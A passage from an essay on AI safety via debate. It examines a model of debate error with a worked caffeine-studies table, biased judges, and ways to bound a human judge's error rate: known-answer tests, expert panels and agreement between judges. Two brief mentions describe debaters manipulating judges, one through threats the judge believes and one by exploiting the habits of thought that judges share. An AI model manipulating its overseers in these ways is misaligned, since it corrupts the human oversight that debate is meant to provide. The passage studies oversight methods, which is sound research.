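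Suppose 20 studies, instead of three, each make it half as likely. The correct probability falls to about 0.006%, but the judge still hears only three studies from each side and ends at 89%. In the table's third case, the studies are the same as in the first, but the judge starts out biased against caffeine, at odds of 1 to 8.

| Case | True answer | Judge's final belief | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
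| Three studies for, three against | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| Three for, 20 against | 0.006% | 89% | 0.89 |
| Three for, three against, biased judge | 89% | 50% | 0.39 |

An oracle model would record no error in any row.

Kovařík and Carey don't analyse biased judges in detail, but they suggest modelling one as a judge who starts from a false view of which worlds are likely, as in the last row, and studying how quickly debate gets worse as the bias grows. They also warn that real debaters may find tactics that the model leaves out. For example, a threat can work on a judge who believes it even if the debater cannot carry it out.

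A developer can define the truth independently of the judge and still not know what it is. Calculating a debate error requires knowing $f(w)$, but people want to use debate on questions where they don't know it. The model is more useful for comparing designs, since it can predict which kinds of questions will leave even a careful judge far from the truth.

### What evidence about judges could look like

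Irving thinks a theory of debate should use assumptions about people that are plausible to begin with, testable by experiment and useful in a proof. Three kinds of experiment could provide evidence about whether the judge gives the intended answers.

**Questions with known answers** are the most direct test, but they cover only what the developer can check. Suppose a developer can check 80% of the questions that reach the judge, and finds an error rate of 1% on those. The judge's overall error rate could then be anything from 0.8%, if all the other answers are right, to 20.8%, if they are all wrong. Testing the judge on more checkable questions hardly narrows this range, because the range comes from the 20% that the developer can't check.

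The questions that nobody can check are also likely to be harder. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports results from research by AI agents on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated tools can measure, and cautions that these results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

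A developer can avoid part of the problem by using questions that experts can answer and the judges can't. But this only tests how debate works when the judges know less than human experts. In the intended use, there are no human experts who know the answers.

**A slower, better-resourced panel.** Irving's suggestion of comparing the judge with a better-resourced team of experts puts limits on the judge's error rate. If the judge and the panel disagree on a fraction $d$ of yes-or-no questions, and the panel is wrong on a fraction $p$, then the judge's error rate $e$ satisfies

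$$|d - p| \;\leq\; e \;\leq\; d + p.$$

If the judge and the panel disagree on 2% of cases and the panel errs on at most 1%, the judge errs on at most 3%. The comparison therefore helps only as far as we already trust the panel. If the two never disagree, we learn only that they are wrong equally often. For example, a panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have endorsed the aether, and a judge who always agreed with them would have made the same mistake.

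The panel should also work without seeing the debaters' or the first judge's conclusions, because Recchia and colleagues reported confirmation bias. The panel is too expensive to check more than a small sample of questions, and that sample has to come from the questions that trained debaters send to the judge.

**Agreement between independent judges.** Comparing the answers of independent judges is the easiest check, because it needs neither known answers nor specialists. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. But agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate, because judges can make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each err independently on 5% of questions. They disagree on 9.5% of questions, and a developer who assumes independence can correctly work back to 5%. Now suppose they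 also share a misconception that makes both wrong on a tenth of all questions, and they still err independently on 5% of the rest. Their disagreement falls to about 8.6%, so the same calculation gives an error rate of 4.5%, although the real rate has risen to 14.5%.

Judges from different backgrounds would probably share fewer misconceptions. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues, a developer could have looked for claims on which the mainstream and sceptical groups gave different answers. But people who disagree about politics may still share habits of thought, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and a debater trained against both groups has a reason to find the habits they share.

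As a related check, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, if this moves the judge's final belief by 40 percentage points under optimal play, optimal play can end at least 20 points from the truth. A small difference is less informative. With three studies for caffeine and 20 against, the judge ends at 89% whichever side speaks first.
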